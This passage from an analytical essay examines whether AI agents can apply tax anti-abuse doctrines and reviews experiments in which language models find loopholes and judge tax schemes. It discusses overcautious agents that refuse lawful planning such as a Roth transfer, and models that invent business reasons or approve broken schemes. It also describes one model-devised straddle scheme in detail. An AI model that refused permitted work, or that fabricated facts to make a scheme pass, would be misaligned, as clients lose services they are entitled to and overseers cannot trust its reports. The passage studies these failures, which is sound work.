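The doctrines answer most of the objection, provided that an agent only declines to take part in a scheme and doesn't police other people. The objection rests on the rule of law, the ideal that people live under published rules they can know in advance and can challenge anyone who applies them wrongly. A tax inspector who thinks a company has abused a deduction must tell the company, which can then reply, go to court and appeal. If an agent refuses to claim the deduction because of the law's purpose, the company gets no hearing and no court reviews the refusal. If the agent leaves the deduction out without saying so, the company may not even notice. And if the same model prepares returns for a million companies, its interpretation of what Congress wanted affects all of them as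 a statute would, without Congress having passed one.

The reply to the rule-of-law objection is that the agent considers purpose through tests that courts already apply to the same return. Section 7701(o) of the tax code and the case law it refers to are both public. An agent that won't claim the $10 million loss from the circle of securities takes nothing from the company, which owes the $2.1 million in tax anyway. The objection holds against an agent that refuses to claim a pension deduction because it thinks profitable companies should pay more tax.

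But the strength of this reply depends on how clear the tests are. If a doctrine is so vague that nobody can tell what it requires, an agent applying it must fill the gap with its own judgment after all.

### Fair notice

Business groups made this complaint about the economic substance doctrine when they asked the Tenth Circuit to rehear *Liberty Global* in June 2026. The *Brief for the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argued that the doctrine applies only after a transaction has taken place, so a company must work out its tax from the code in advance and also predict when the IRS and the courts will depart from the code's wording. The brief cited a remark by the IRS in 2000 that some disputes take eight or nine years to resolve.

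The National Taxpayers Union Foundation blamed the IRS for much of the uncertainty. In 2010 the IRS and the Treasury announced that they did not intend to publish general guidance on the types of transactions the doctrine covers, and the Foundation called the result "regulation by litigation". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the American Forest & Paper Association argued that people who rely in good faith on express provisions cannot foresee how courts will apply such an unsettled doctrine, and that strict penalties without fair notice raise due process concerns.

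Liberty Global is a poor example of an unsuspecting taxpayer, since section 7701(o) had been in the code for eight years when the company carried out Project Soy. The government's reply to the petition called the transactions "economically meaningless", according to Pinner's *Keep Liberty Global's Loss In $2.4B Tax Row, 10th Circ. Told* (2026). *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026), a post on a tax-procedure blog, called the steps "farcical".

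The complaint is stronger for the next company, whose plan may be less extreme. The Tenth Circuit denied a rehearing in August without giving reasons, so it has not answered the groups that asked for a clearer test, or Judge Eid, who made much the same complaint in dissent.

Fair notice also matters more for the penalty than for the tax. A company that wrongly expected a deduction to succeed has to pay the same tax as others in its position, which may be a shock but is hard to call a punishment. A further 20% or 40%, with no good-faith defence, looks much more like a punishment. The penalty is at least set by statute, although the statute does not define the crucial word "relevant".

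None of this gives an agent a reason to ignore the doctrine, because doing so would only leave its principal unprepared for the penalty.

### Holiday homes and a judgment from the future

In *Cussens*, the Irish dispute about holiday homes, the owners complained that the court had applied the law retroactively. The Irish tax authority demanded more VAT in August 2004, but the European Court of Justice did not decide *Halifax* until 2006. According to VATupdate, the owners argued that removing their exemption in this way would breach legal certainty and their legitimate expectations (what they could reasonably rely on the law to be).

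The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that its interpretation of EU law is how people ought to have understood that law from the day it came into force. National courts must therefore normally apply the interpretation to earlier transactions too. The Court could have limited the effect of *Halifax* to the future only in that judgment itself, and it did not.

This answer explains why a court may apply *Halifax* to leases from 2002, but not how three property owners could have known about the principle then. They had some warning, because the court had set out its test for abuse in the starch case in 2000, though only for farm subsidies. The principle was still imprecise in 2017, when the court's adviser in *Cussens* called it "somewhat underdeveloped", according to Tax Journal's *Applying the Halifax principle to land transactions* (2017).

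If a later judgment states what the law already was, as the court sees it, then an agent that correctly predicted the judgment in 2002 would have been applying existing law. But an agent could also have researched the question carefully that year, told the owners that their plan worked, and turned out to be wrong. An agent instructed to follow the law can reasonably be expected to make a careful forecast, but not to know what a court will later decide.

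### Do anti-avoidance rules breach the rule of law?

Prebble and Prebble (2010), in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach ...*, conclude that these rules breach the rule of law, but defend them. They start from Hart's observation that every rule has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover skateboards. They suggest that general anti-avoidance rules are arguably "nothing but penumbras", because a legislature enacts a general rule when it can't list the schemes it wants to stop and ban them one by one.

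They cite three philosophers to explain why legal certainty matters. John Rawls thought that people whose legal rights are uncertain can't be sure how free they are. Friedrich Hayek thought unpredictable rules coerce people, because people who don't know the law in advance can't choose whether to come under it. Joseph Raz thought unpredictable law offends human dignity because it leads people to plan and then frustrates their plans.

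The Prebbles still think the rules are justified. They argue that more detailed legislation doesn't solve the problem, because people find more ways around it, and that successful avoidance is unfair, because two people in the same economic position pay different amounts of tax. They also say that the people these rules catch almost always know they have been doing at least some tax planning, usually of an aggressive kind. Kujinga, in *Factors that limit the efficacy of general anti-avoidance rules*, adds that such rules give a kind of notice, because taxpayers learn from them that permissible avoidance has limits.

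The Prebbles state the main objection to their view in Hayek's terms. A society commits itself to the rule of law because it will sometimes be tempted to make exceptions, so it can't drop the commitment whenever keeping it seems to do too much harm. They reply that tax avoidance is unusual because it depends on the law's formality. An avoider uses courts' respect for the exact wording of a law to defeat its purpose. In a later chapter, the Prebbles conclude that departing from the rule of law in this case does not weaken it.

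The Prebbles' reply is persuasive about circular schemes but less so about a family like the Benensons, who used a combination of tax breaks that Congress had probably never considered. The Prebbles also concede that certainty matters much more where the state imposes criminal punishment, which fits the narrower role of purpose in criminal law.

"Nothing but penumbras" seems too strong, though. In *Challenge Corporation* (1986), a New Zealand appeal that the Prebbles discuss, Lord Templeman gave a simple test for avoidance, which is whether the taxpayer gets the tax result of a loss or an expense without really suffering it. By that test, the circle of securities is a core case of avoidance, because the company claims to have lost $10 million and still has the money. The sale of the packaging firm is clearly not avoidance, because the company received $10 million less than it had paid.

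An older Australian case shows what it means for an agent to rely on the courts' view of a law's purpose. Farmers could average their income over several years for tax purposes, because farm income can vary a lot from year to year. Cridland, a university student, bought an interest in a farming trust that entitled him to one dollar a year. He then claimed to be a farmer and spread his later salary back over his years as a student. The High Court allowed this in 1977 despite the country's general anti-avoidance rule. Its Chief Justice, Garfield Barwick, believed Parliament had to specify tax liabilities with "unambiguous clarity".

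The Prebbles think Cridland should almost certainly have lost, and he had plainly defeated the purpose of the averaging rule. Even so, an agent advising another student in Australia in 1978 should have said that the scheme would probably work. If it had refused because it thought the courts were wrong about purpose, it would have been imposing its own standard, which is the risk described in the rule-of-law objection. The right advice would have changed in 1981, when the Australian Parliament enacted a new anti-avoidance rule.

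### Declining a scheme and policing other people

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026) describes three roles that AI agents may have in a legal system. Agents are subjects of law in practice, because their actions can comply with it or break it. They become consumers of law when they make contracts or go to court, and producers and enforcers of law when they write, interpret or administer it. The demand for notice, a hearing and an appeal applies mainly to enforcers.

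A company's agent that refuses to claim the circular loss is acting as a subject of law. The company keeps every procedure it had before. It can file the return itself, find an accountant who disagrees with the agent, or pay the tax and sue for a refund, as Liberty Global did. It loses only the agent's help, and the agent should say openly that it is refusing.

Suppose instead that the agent reports the company to the IRS, or that an agent paying a retailer's bills withholds money from a supplier it suspects of a VAT scheme. In both cases the agent makes somebody suffer a consequence because of its own forecast, and the supplier may not know why the money is late. The anti-abuse doctrines do not authorise this. They determine what taxpayers owe and give powers to courts and tax authorities, but they give private parties no general power to act against suspected avoiders.

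The rules for human advisers make a similar distinction. Under Circular 230, an American tax practitioner who discovers an error in a client's return must tell the client about it and explain the consequences, but has no general duty to tell the IRS. Legislatures have enacted specific reporting duties, and an agent should comply with those that apply to it. But in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the part of one reporting scheme that required lawyers to notify other advisers about a client's arrangement, because it interfered with confidential communication between lawyers and clients.

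An agent in a government office is more often an enforcer. If it refuses an export refund because it suspects abuse, the applicant is dealing with the state and should get reasons, a chance to reply and a way to challenge the refusal in court. It is safer for the agent to flag the suspicion and leave the decision to an official.

The line between restraint and enforcement depends on people having alternatives. If three models prepared nearly all tax returns and all of them refused a certain deduction, few people could claim it in practice, even if the courts would allow it. Kolt warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle as AI agents take on these roles.

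An agent's forecast is also much weaker than a judgment. Unlike a forecast, a court's ruling settles the dispute. The court rules after both sides have argued, it must usually give reasons, and the loser can generally appeal. The agent has usually heard only its principal's account of the facts. It should therefore present its forecast as an estimate, with the authorities it relied on and the best argument against its view. An agent advising on Project Soy in 2018 could have predicted a loss and still set out much of what Judge Eid later wrote in dissent.

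### When an agent refuses too much

An agent could easily use these doctrines to refuse lawful planning. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation gives the example of a saver who moves money from an ordinary investment account into a Roth retirement account for the tax benefit. She has exactly as much money afterwards. An agent that applied only the two conditions in section 7701(o) would conclude that the transfer failed both. It might similarly reject an investment in restoring a historic building if the investment was worthwhile only because of the tax credit.

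No sensible court would treat the Roth transfer as abuse, because Congress created these accounts for people to put savings in. The agent's mistake is not asking whether the doctrine is relevant. The Foundation uses the example to argue that courts should apply the doctrine narrowly, but it is also a good test of whether an agent understands the doctrine.

The Prebbles doubt that anti-avoidance rules deter legitimate tax planning. One of them often asked at meetings of tax professionals for examples of seemingly legitimate transactions that taxpayers had rejected for fear of such a rule, and nobody offered one. This evidence is informal, and people easily forget plans they abandoned. It also concerns human advisers, whose clients pay them to find savings. A developer that expects public criticism if its agent builds a tax shelter, but little if the agent misses a deduction, may well train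 the agent to be more timid than an accountant.

An agent's mistakes are harder to detect when it claims too little than when it claims too much. An auditor may notice an excessive claim and a court may correct it, but the tax authority has no reason to challenge a claim that is too small, so no dispute reaches a court. The agent's developers might then take the absence of disputes as a sign that it was working well.

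The client has the first chance to correct the error, but only if the agent lists what it declined to claim and why. In the United States, a taxpayer who has overpaid generally has three years from filing the return to ask for a refund, so a client who gets a second opinion early can still recover the money. Developers can test their agents on cases that taxpayers won, such as the pipeline lease in *Barclays Mercantile* or the Horns' straddles, as well as on the famous cases that taxpayers lost.

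Tax authorities could help by publishing examples of planning they accept, but some people want them to say less. Regulatory Toolkit's *Tax law and policy* describes a proposal that New Zealand's tax authority stop giving taxpayers binding advance rulings on whether the general anti-avoidance rule applies to them, and refrain from issuing interpretation statements about how the rule operates. Presumably the worry is that precise guidance would show avoiders how far they could go. That risk is real, but without such guidance, an honest agent would find it harder to tell lawful planning from abuse.

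### Thousands of schemes and a few judgments

Courts review tax schemes slowly. In *Blum v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, the Tenth Circuit ruled in November 2026 on a dispute dating back to tax year 1999. Scott Blum had claimed a $78.5 million loss from a tax shelter, and the IRS wanted about $22 million in taxes and penalties. His partnership had already lost a challenge to the finding that the shelter lacked economic substance. In the 2026 appeal, he argued that the IRS had acted too late, but the court held that he should have raised that argument in the earlier case.

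Such delays are manageable partly because good schemes have been expensive to design. Software could lower that cost, since language models in simulated settings have already found many loopholes and worked around attempts to close them. Suppose the IRS can take 50 new schemes to court each year. It can challenge a quarter of them if advisers devise 200, but only one in 400 if software devises 20,000. Thousands of companies may have used each of the remaining schemes before anyone examines it.

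Machine-scale search is a reason to hold agents to a stricter standard than human advisers. American rules let a tax preparer take an ordinary position without disclosing it if it has about a 40% chance of success. That may be tolerable when an adviser takes a few such positions a year. If agents found every 40% position in the tax code and took all of them for every client, about six in ten would be wrong, and hardly anyone would check. A developer might therefore tell its agent to take only positions with, say, an 80% chance of success.

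But then a company's tax would depend on who prepared its return. A company with a human accountant could claim a deduction with a 70% chance of success, while a competitor that used an agent could not. Most of the deductions lost this way would be valid. The developer would also have invented a rule that no legislature passed, and the objection is that agents do exactly this.

Existing standards can also do more than they seem to if agents apply them properly. Suppose an adviser considers ten ordinary plans, eight of which a court would uphold, and an agent searches 1,000 possible schemes, only ten of which a court would uphold. Each has a 90% chance of judging a plan correctly, whether or not a court would uphold it.

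| | Adviser with ordinary plans | Agent searching for schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Plans considered | 10 | 1,000 |
| Plans a court would uphold | 8 | 10 |
| Good plans approved, on average | 7.2 | 9 |
| Bad plans approved, on average | 0.2 | 99 |
| Share of approved plans that a court would uphold | 97% | 8% |

The agent is as good a lawyer as the adviser, but it searches so widely that 92% of the schemes it approves would fail. An agent that reported a 90% chance of success for such a scheme would be badly wrong, because the true chance is 8%, far below what even the most lenient standard requires. The agent can therefore reject these schemes without a stricter standard if it takes account of how it found them.

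Disclosure is probably the best response to the many remaining positions, which really do have a 40% chance. Since 2004 Britain has required promoters of certain tax schemes to report them to the tax authority, and a 2018 EU directive requires advisers to report some cross-border arrangements within 30 days. A legislature could extend such duties to schemes that software finds. Developers could also tell the authorities about a type of loophole without naming any client. Officials would need their own software to read thousands of reports, but they could at least respond before everyone had used a scheme.

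Faster legislation would also help, although it can deny people the chance to comment, as happened when the Treasury skipped public comment on its regulation against schemes like Project Soy. Each new patch also gives the software new wording to search for loopholes. General doctrines are useful because a court can apply them to a scheme nobody had thought of when the legislature wrote the rule.

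If disclosure and better forecasts were not enough, a legislature, which already sets the standards for human preparers, could set a higher standard for returns that AI agents prepare. Companies would know the standard in advance and could challenge it in court or lobby to change it.

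## How well do AI systems apply these doctrines?

Published experiments show that language models can find gaps in the wording of rules, and that models consider a rule's purpose when they judge simple cases. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether a model knows when a court would apply an anti-abuse doctrine, and almost none about whether an agent would act on that knowledge without a reminder.

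An agent asked to cut the tax on the $10 million factory gain would need all three abilities. It would have to find a gap in the wording, like the one behind the circle of securities, recognise that a doctrine closes the gap, and then leave the loss off the return even though nobody had mentioned the doctrine. A model that is good at one of these may be bad at the others.

### Finding a gap in the wording

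*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) describes the experiment closest to tax practice. The researchers turned 36 known American tax schemes into detailed test cases, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of avoidance transactions. Each case took an expert at least nine hours to prepare, because the public descriptions leave out the steps that make a scheme work.

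In one experiment, researchers gave OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a scheme to achieve it. A tax expert graded the answers. o1-preview produced a working scheme in 11 of 36 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a straddle, the pair of opposite bets that the Horns used, but several investors hold the two contracts through a common fund. The fund closes the losing contract while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. The other investors then put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, and the fund closes the winning contract later in the same year. If each contract moves by $1 million and the taxpayer's share falls from 90% to 10%, the taxpayer reports a loss of $900,000 and a gain of $100,000, although the straddle broke even.

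The expert gave this scheme the top grade, which meant that it worked under the legal texts supplied and made basic commercial sense. The scheme could still fail under the economic substance doctrine, because a court might well object that the two contracts cancel each other out.

Liu and colleagues tested a much wider range of rules. Of their 72 simulated settings, 32 reproduce real regulations without the amendments that later closed their loopholes, 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and 20 move those planted loopholes into invented worlds. The model was shown the regulation and the points each outcome earned, and its task was to score highly. It wrote six plans in each of ten rounds, a second model simulated the consequences, and training reinforced the plans that did best. After each successful exploit, the system wrote a rule against it and added that rule to the next prompt.

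After training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that anybody can download, rediscovered 61.25% of the historical loopholes. Four smaller open-weight models found between 46% and 52%. Training explains only part of Qwen's result, because the untrained model found 53.75% when it wrote 60 plans. Qwen may have read about some of these loopholes, since they are public. But the trained models also found about half of the loopholes in the invented worlds, where memory would have helped less.

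These results concern only gaps in wording. The simulation closed each loophole with a specific new rule and included no general doctrine for a model to recognise.

### Recognising that a doctrine closes the gap

The prototype in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* shows what a search over literal rules leaves out. It starts with an American company that owns a patent. A search program can set up subsidiaries in other countries and license or transfer the patent from one company to another. The program selects for structures with high after-tax profit and, where several tax reductions apply, uses the largest.

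One of the most profitable structures was the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. In the program's version, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to companies elsewhere.

The researchers had encoded about a dozen legal sources, including the Dutch corporation tax statute and the American regulations under section 7701 that let a business choose its tax form, but not section 7701(o), fraus legis or the EU prohibition of abuse. The program could therefore find the structure but not assess whether a court would accept it. Adding the doctrines would be hard, because a list of who owns and licenses a patent does not show whether anybody had a business reason for the arrangement.

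The researchers also wanted the program to learn a rule that would stop avoidance, so they labelled a structure as avoidance if its after-tax profit exceeded a threshold. Real finance companies in Dublin, like those in *Cadbury Schweppes*, could exceed such a threshold just by paying a low tax rate, which EU law allows.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether four language models could tell working schemes from broken ones in a set of 36. Three of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and the fourth was an older baseline, Llama 3.3. The researchers asked each model whether it was "correct" that a scheme met its goals, and separately whether that claim was at least "viable", which stood for the lenient reasonable basis standard that applies to disclosed positions. The table shows how many schemes each model approved without the help of an expert's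 analysis.

| Model | Original scheme "viable" | Original scheme "correct" | Broken scheme "viable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 26 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 22 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 31 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 26 | 31 |

The researchers broke each scheme by changing one step. In one of the original schemes, a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20, and passes it through trusts so that an American can claim the $80 loss. This works only if the American receives a certain power over the trust property. In the broken version, the foreigner receives that power instead. No expert would call the broken version viable, but Claude Sonnet 4 approved more than half of the broken schemes.

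The models often approved such schemes by assuming helpful facts they had not been given, so the researchers rewrote the broken steps until all three reasoning models stopped calling any of them "correct". Because of this rewriting, the three models' perfect score on that question is not evidence of skill.

Approving a broken scheme is a mistake about the wording, though, and the experiment provides little evidence of how well models apply doctrine. Each prompt contained only the legal texts on which the scheme relied and asked for an answer based on them, so a model could read those texts correctly and still be wrong about what a court would do. The paper notes that many viable schemes would fail in court, but it does not identify which of the 36 would, so the table doesn't show whether Gemini's 31 approvals are better or worse than Claude's 22.

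### Do models read rules literally?

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) tested the role of purpose more directly, using everyday rules. In one case, a restaurant bans dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb its customers. A customer who brings a well-behaved guide dog breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, while one who brings a squawking parrot defeats the purpose without breaking the wording. The researchers asked 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, whether the customer had broken the rule.

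Both wording and purpose influenced the people and every model. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers also wrote new cases after the models were trained. Both people and models gave slightly less weight to the wording in these cases. The August 2026 version of the paper covers 13 models and reports that purpose still influenced them when the instructions changed. Most models showed no detectable change when given more time to reason, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss relied more on purpose.

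This is good evidence that models can look past the words of a rule. But the researchers told them the purpose in one sentence, while Judge Hand had to find it in committee reports and earlier cases. Relying on purpose can also be wrong. A model that punished the parrot's owner under a rule about dogs would make the mistake the Supreme Court avoided in *McBoyle*, the case of the stolen aeroplane.

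An experiment in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) seems at first to show the opposite. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision inconsistent with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. Posner called the AI "a formalist" in a 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He suggested this may be a weakness, because law students also apply the law rigidly and few people would want them as judges.

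Formalism could be a strength in applying anti-abuse doctrines. A formalist in Posner's sense ignores sympathy and follows legal sources, which include *Gregory* and the appeal ruling in *Coltec*. Such a judge would ignore the wider spirit of the law but could still apply statutory purpose. The war crimes case can't show whether GPT-4o would follow precedent against the literal words of a statute, as a tax case would require.

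### The same question, a different answer

A model that understands a doctrine may still apply it unreliably. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real disputes between two parties and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each one repeatedly, with the randomness setting at its minimum. All three models sometimes gave different answers to the same question about who should win.

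Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answers. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models about 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation device counts as a car "accessory". They worded each question in nine ways, for example by replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes". These changes could lead to very different conclusions, and the models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of ordinary people. More recent work described in *Speaking of Language* (2026) suggests that the leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than small ones, though they still give some implausible answers.

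These findings are compatible with those of Nunes and colleagues, who looked for patterns across many responses to fairly simple cases. But a company filing a return needs the right answer in its own case. An agent could ask itself the same question several times in different words and treat disagreement among its answers as a reason for caution.

Asking about the doctrine separately may also help. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested models on 57 rules for AI conduct and found that they reported fewer violations of a rule when given all the rules together than when given that rule alone. If the same happens with legislation, an agent that checks a return against the whole tax code at once could miss a problem under section 7701(o) that it would have caught if asked about that section separately.

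### Acting without being told

Liu and colleagues asked their main model to review the loophole plans it had produced, and it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It did better when a plan raised an explicit legal or ethical issue and worse when the plan relied on ambiguous procedures or on how several institutions interact. Project Soy was of this second kind because it combined Belgian company law with American tax law. The researchers also tried changing the training process, which had little effect, but they caution that this does not rule out an effective defence.

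A model may also identify a problem without acting on it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. They refused 75.4% of the time, even though they engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases. Refusing such requests is the opposite mistake from building a tax shelter. An agent with the same habit might refuse to move a saver's money into a Roth account even if it could explain why Congress allows the transfer. This is speculative, because Pattison's users wanted to evade rules, while the saver is using one.

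Neither experiment gave a model the relevant instruction, to pursue a client's goal while following the law. The models in the simulations had to respect the rules listed in their prompts and were given no suggestion that the law might contain anything more.

### Is "AI literalism" the problem?

Pramod Kumar Siva, an international tax practitioner, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026) that AI is structurally unsuited to these doctrines. Section 351 of the tax code, for example, lets owners transfer property to a company in return for shares without paying tax at that point. Siva says a model could get every formal condition right and still be unable to tell that the owners' only purpose was to defer tax, resulting in a "technically perfect sham". He also expects models to plan a scheme step by step without noticing that a court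 would treat the steps as one.

Siva reports no tests of his own, and the strong version of his claim looks wrong. Models do respond to purpose, at least in simple cases, and they can read the doctrines in statutes and judgments.

His warning that models make up business reasons is better supported, since Blair-Stanek and colleagues also saw models assume facts to make a scheme work. Invented reasons are especially dangerous under the economic substance doctrine, because one of its conditions concerns the taxpayer's actual purpose. If an agent writes down a plausible business reason that the company never had, it has moved from avoidance towards evasion.

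He also warns that models sometimes apply one region's precedents to a taxpayer in another, which matters now that American courts disagree about when the doctrine is relevant. His other warning is about invented cases, and he cites *Thomas v. Commissioner*, in which the U.S. Tax Court struck out a memorandum that relied on them.

The tax experiments point more to what Blair-Stanek and colleagues call agreement bias, a tendency to say that a scheme works, than to literalism. A reminder about purpose is the remedy for literalism, but a model with agreement bias may accept the reminder and then find a purpose that suits the client. It would make more sense to have a second model, which doesn't know what the client wants, look for reasons the scheme would fail. Even that might not be enough, because models were also bad at grading other models' schemes. Claude Sonnet 4 graded half of them higher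 than the expert did.

### What nobody knows about current models

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. Liu and colleagues trained only modest-sized open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 5, used in the experiments on everyday rules, is more recent.

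Current models are probably better at finding gaps, since the reasoning models already did much better than the older baseline at filling in a scheme's missing step. It is unknown whether they have improved as much at recognising when a doctrine applies. If they haven't, they may be more dangerous tax advisers than the models they replaced, because they would find more schemes and approve many that a court would reject.

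### A test that would settle more

A better test would use matched pairs of schemes, one upheld in court and one struck down, with as few other differences as possible. The judgments should date from after the model's training ended, so that the results aren't in its training data, and the model should have no internet access.

Some cases nearly supply a pair by themselves. In the Dutch "Coffee" case of December 2025, for example, the Hoge Raad found abuse in only one part of a loan. A model whose training ended before that month could be asked to predict the result for each part.

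Natural pairs of cases are rare, so experts would have to write others by changing one decisive fact in a real case. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) applies this idea to legal reasoning more generally. A change to a legally relevant fact should be able to change the model's answer, but an irrelevant change should not. In the tax test, the answer should depend on whether the securities return to the company that sold them, but not on the company's name. Experts instead of a court would decide the altered cases, so the researchers should keep only those on which several experts agree. They should also drop cases that a taxpayer won because the government missed a deadline or forgot an argument.

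Each scheme could then test the three abilities in turn:

- **Finding the gap:** The model gets the statute and the client's goal, and proposes a plan.
- **Recognising the doctrine:** The model estimates the chance that a court would uphold the scheme. Half of the prompts mention the relevant doctrine and half don't, which would show whether the model knows a doctrine but fails to think of it.
- **Acting on it:** An agent prepares the client's return, with instructions only to keep the tax low and follow the law.

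If the model estimates that a scheme has a 10% chance of being upheld in court and the agent still claims the deduction, the agent has recognised the problem but not acted on it. Refusing to claim the deduction when the estimate is 90% is overcautious.

A pair of forecasts should count as correct only if the model gets both right. A model that rejects every scheme would be correct on half of them but would score zero on the pairs, and one that guesses at random would score about 25%. With 40 pairs, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out guessing but too large to show that a model scoring 70% is better.

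Researchers can test models on pending cases, whose outcomes the models cannot have memorized. They could ask several models for the probability that the taxpayer in *Harty* will keep the benefit of the instalment sale, publish the answers, and compare them with the Tax Court's eventual ruling.
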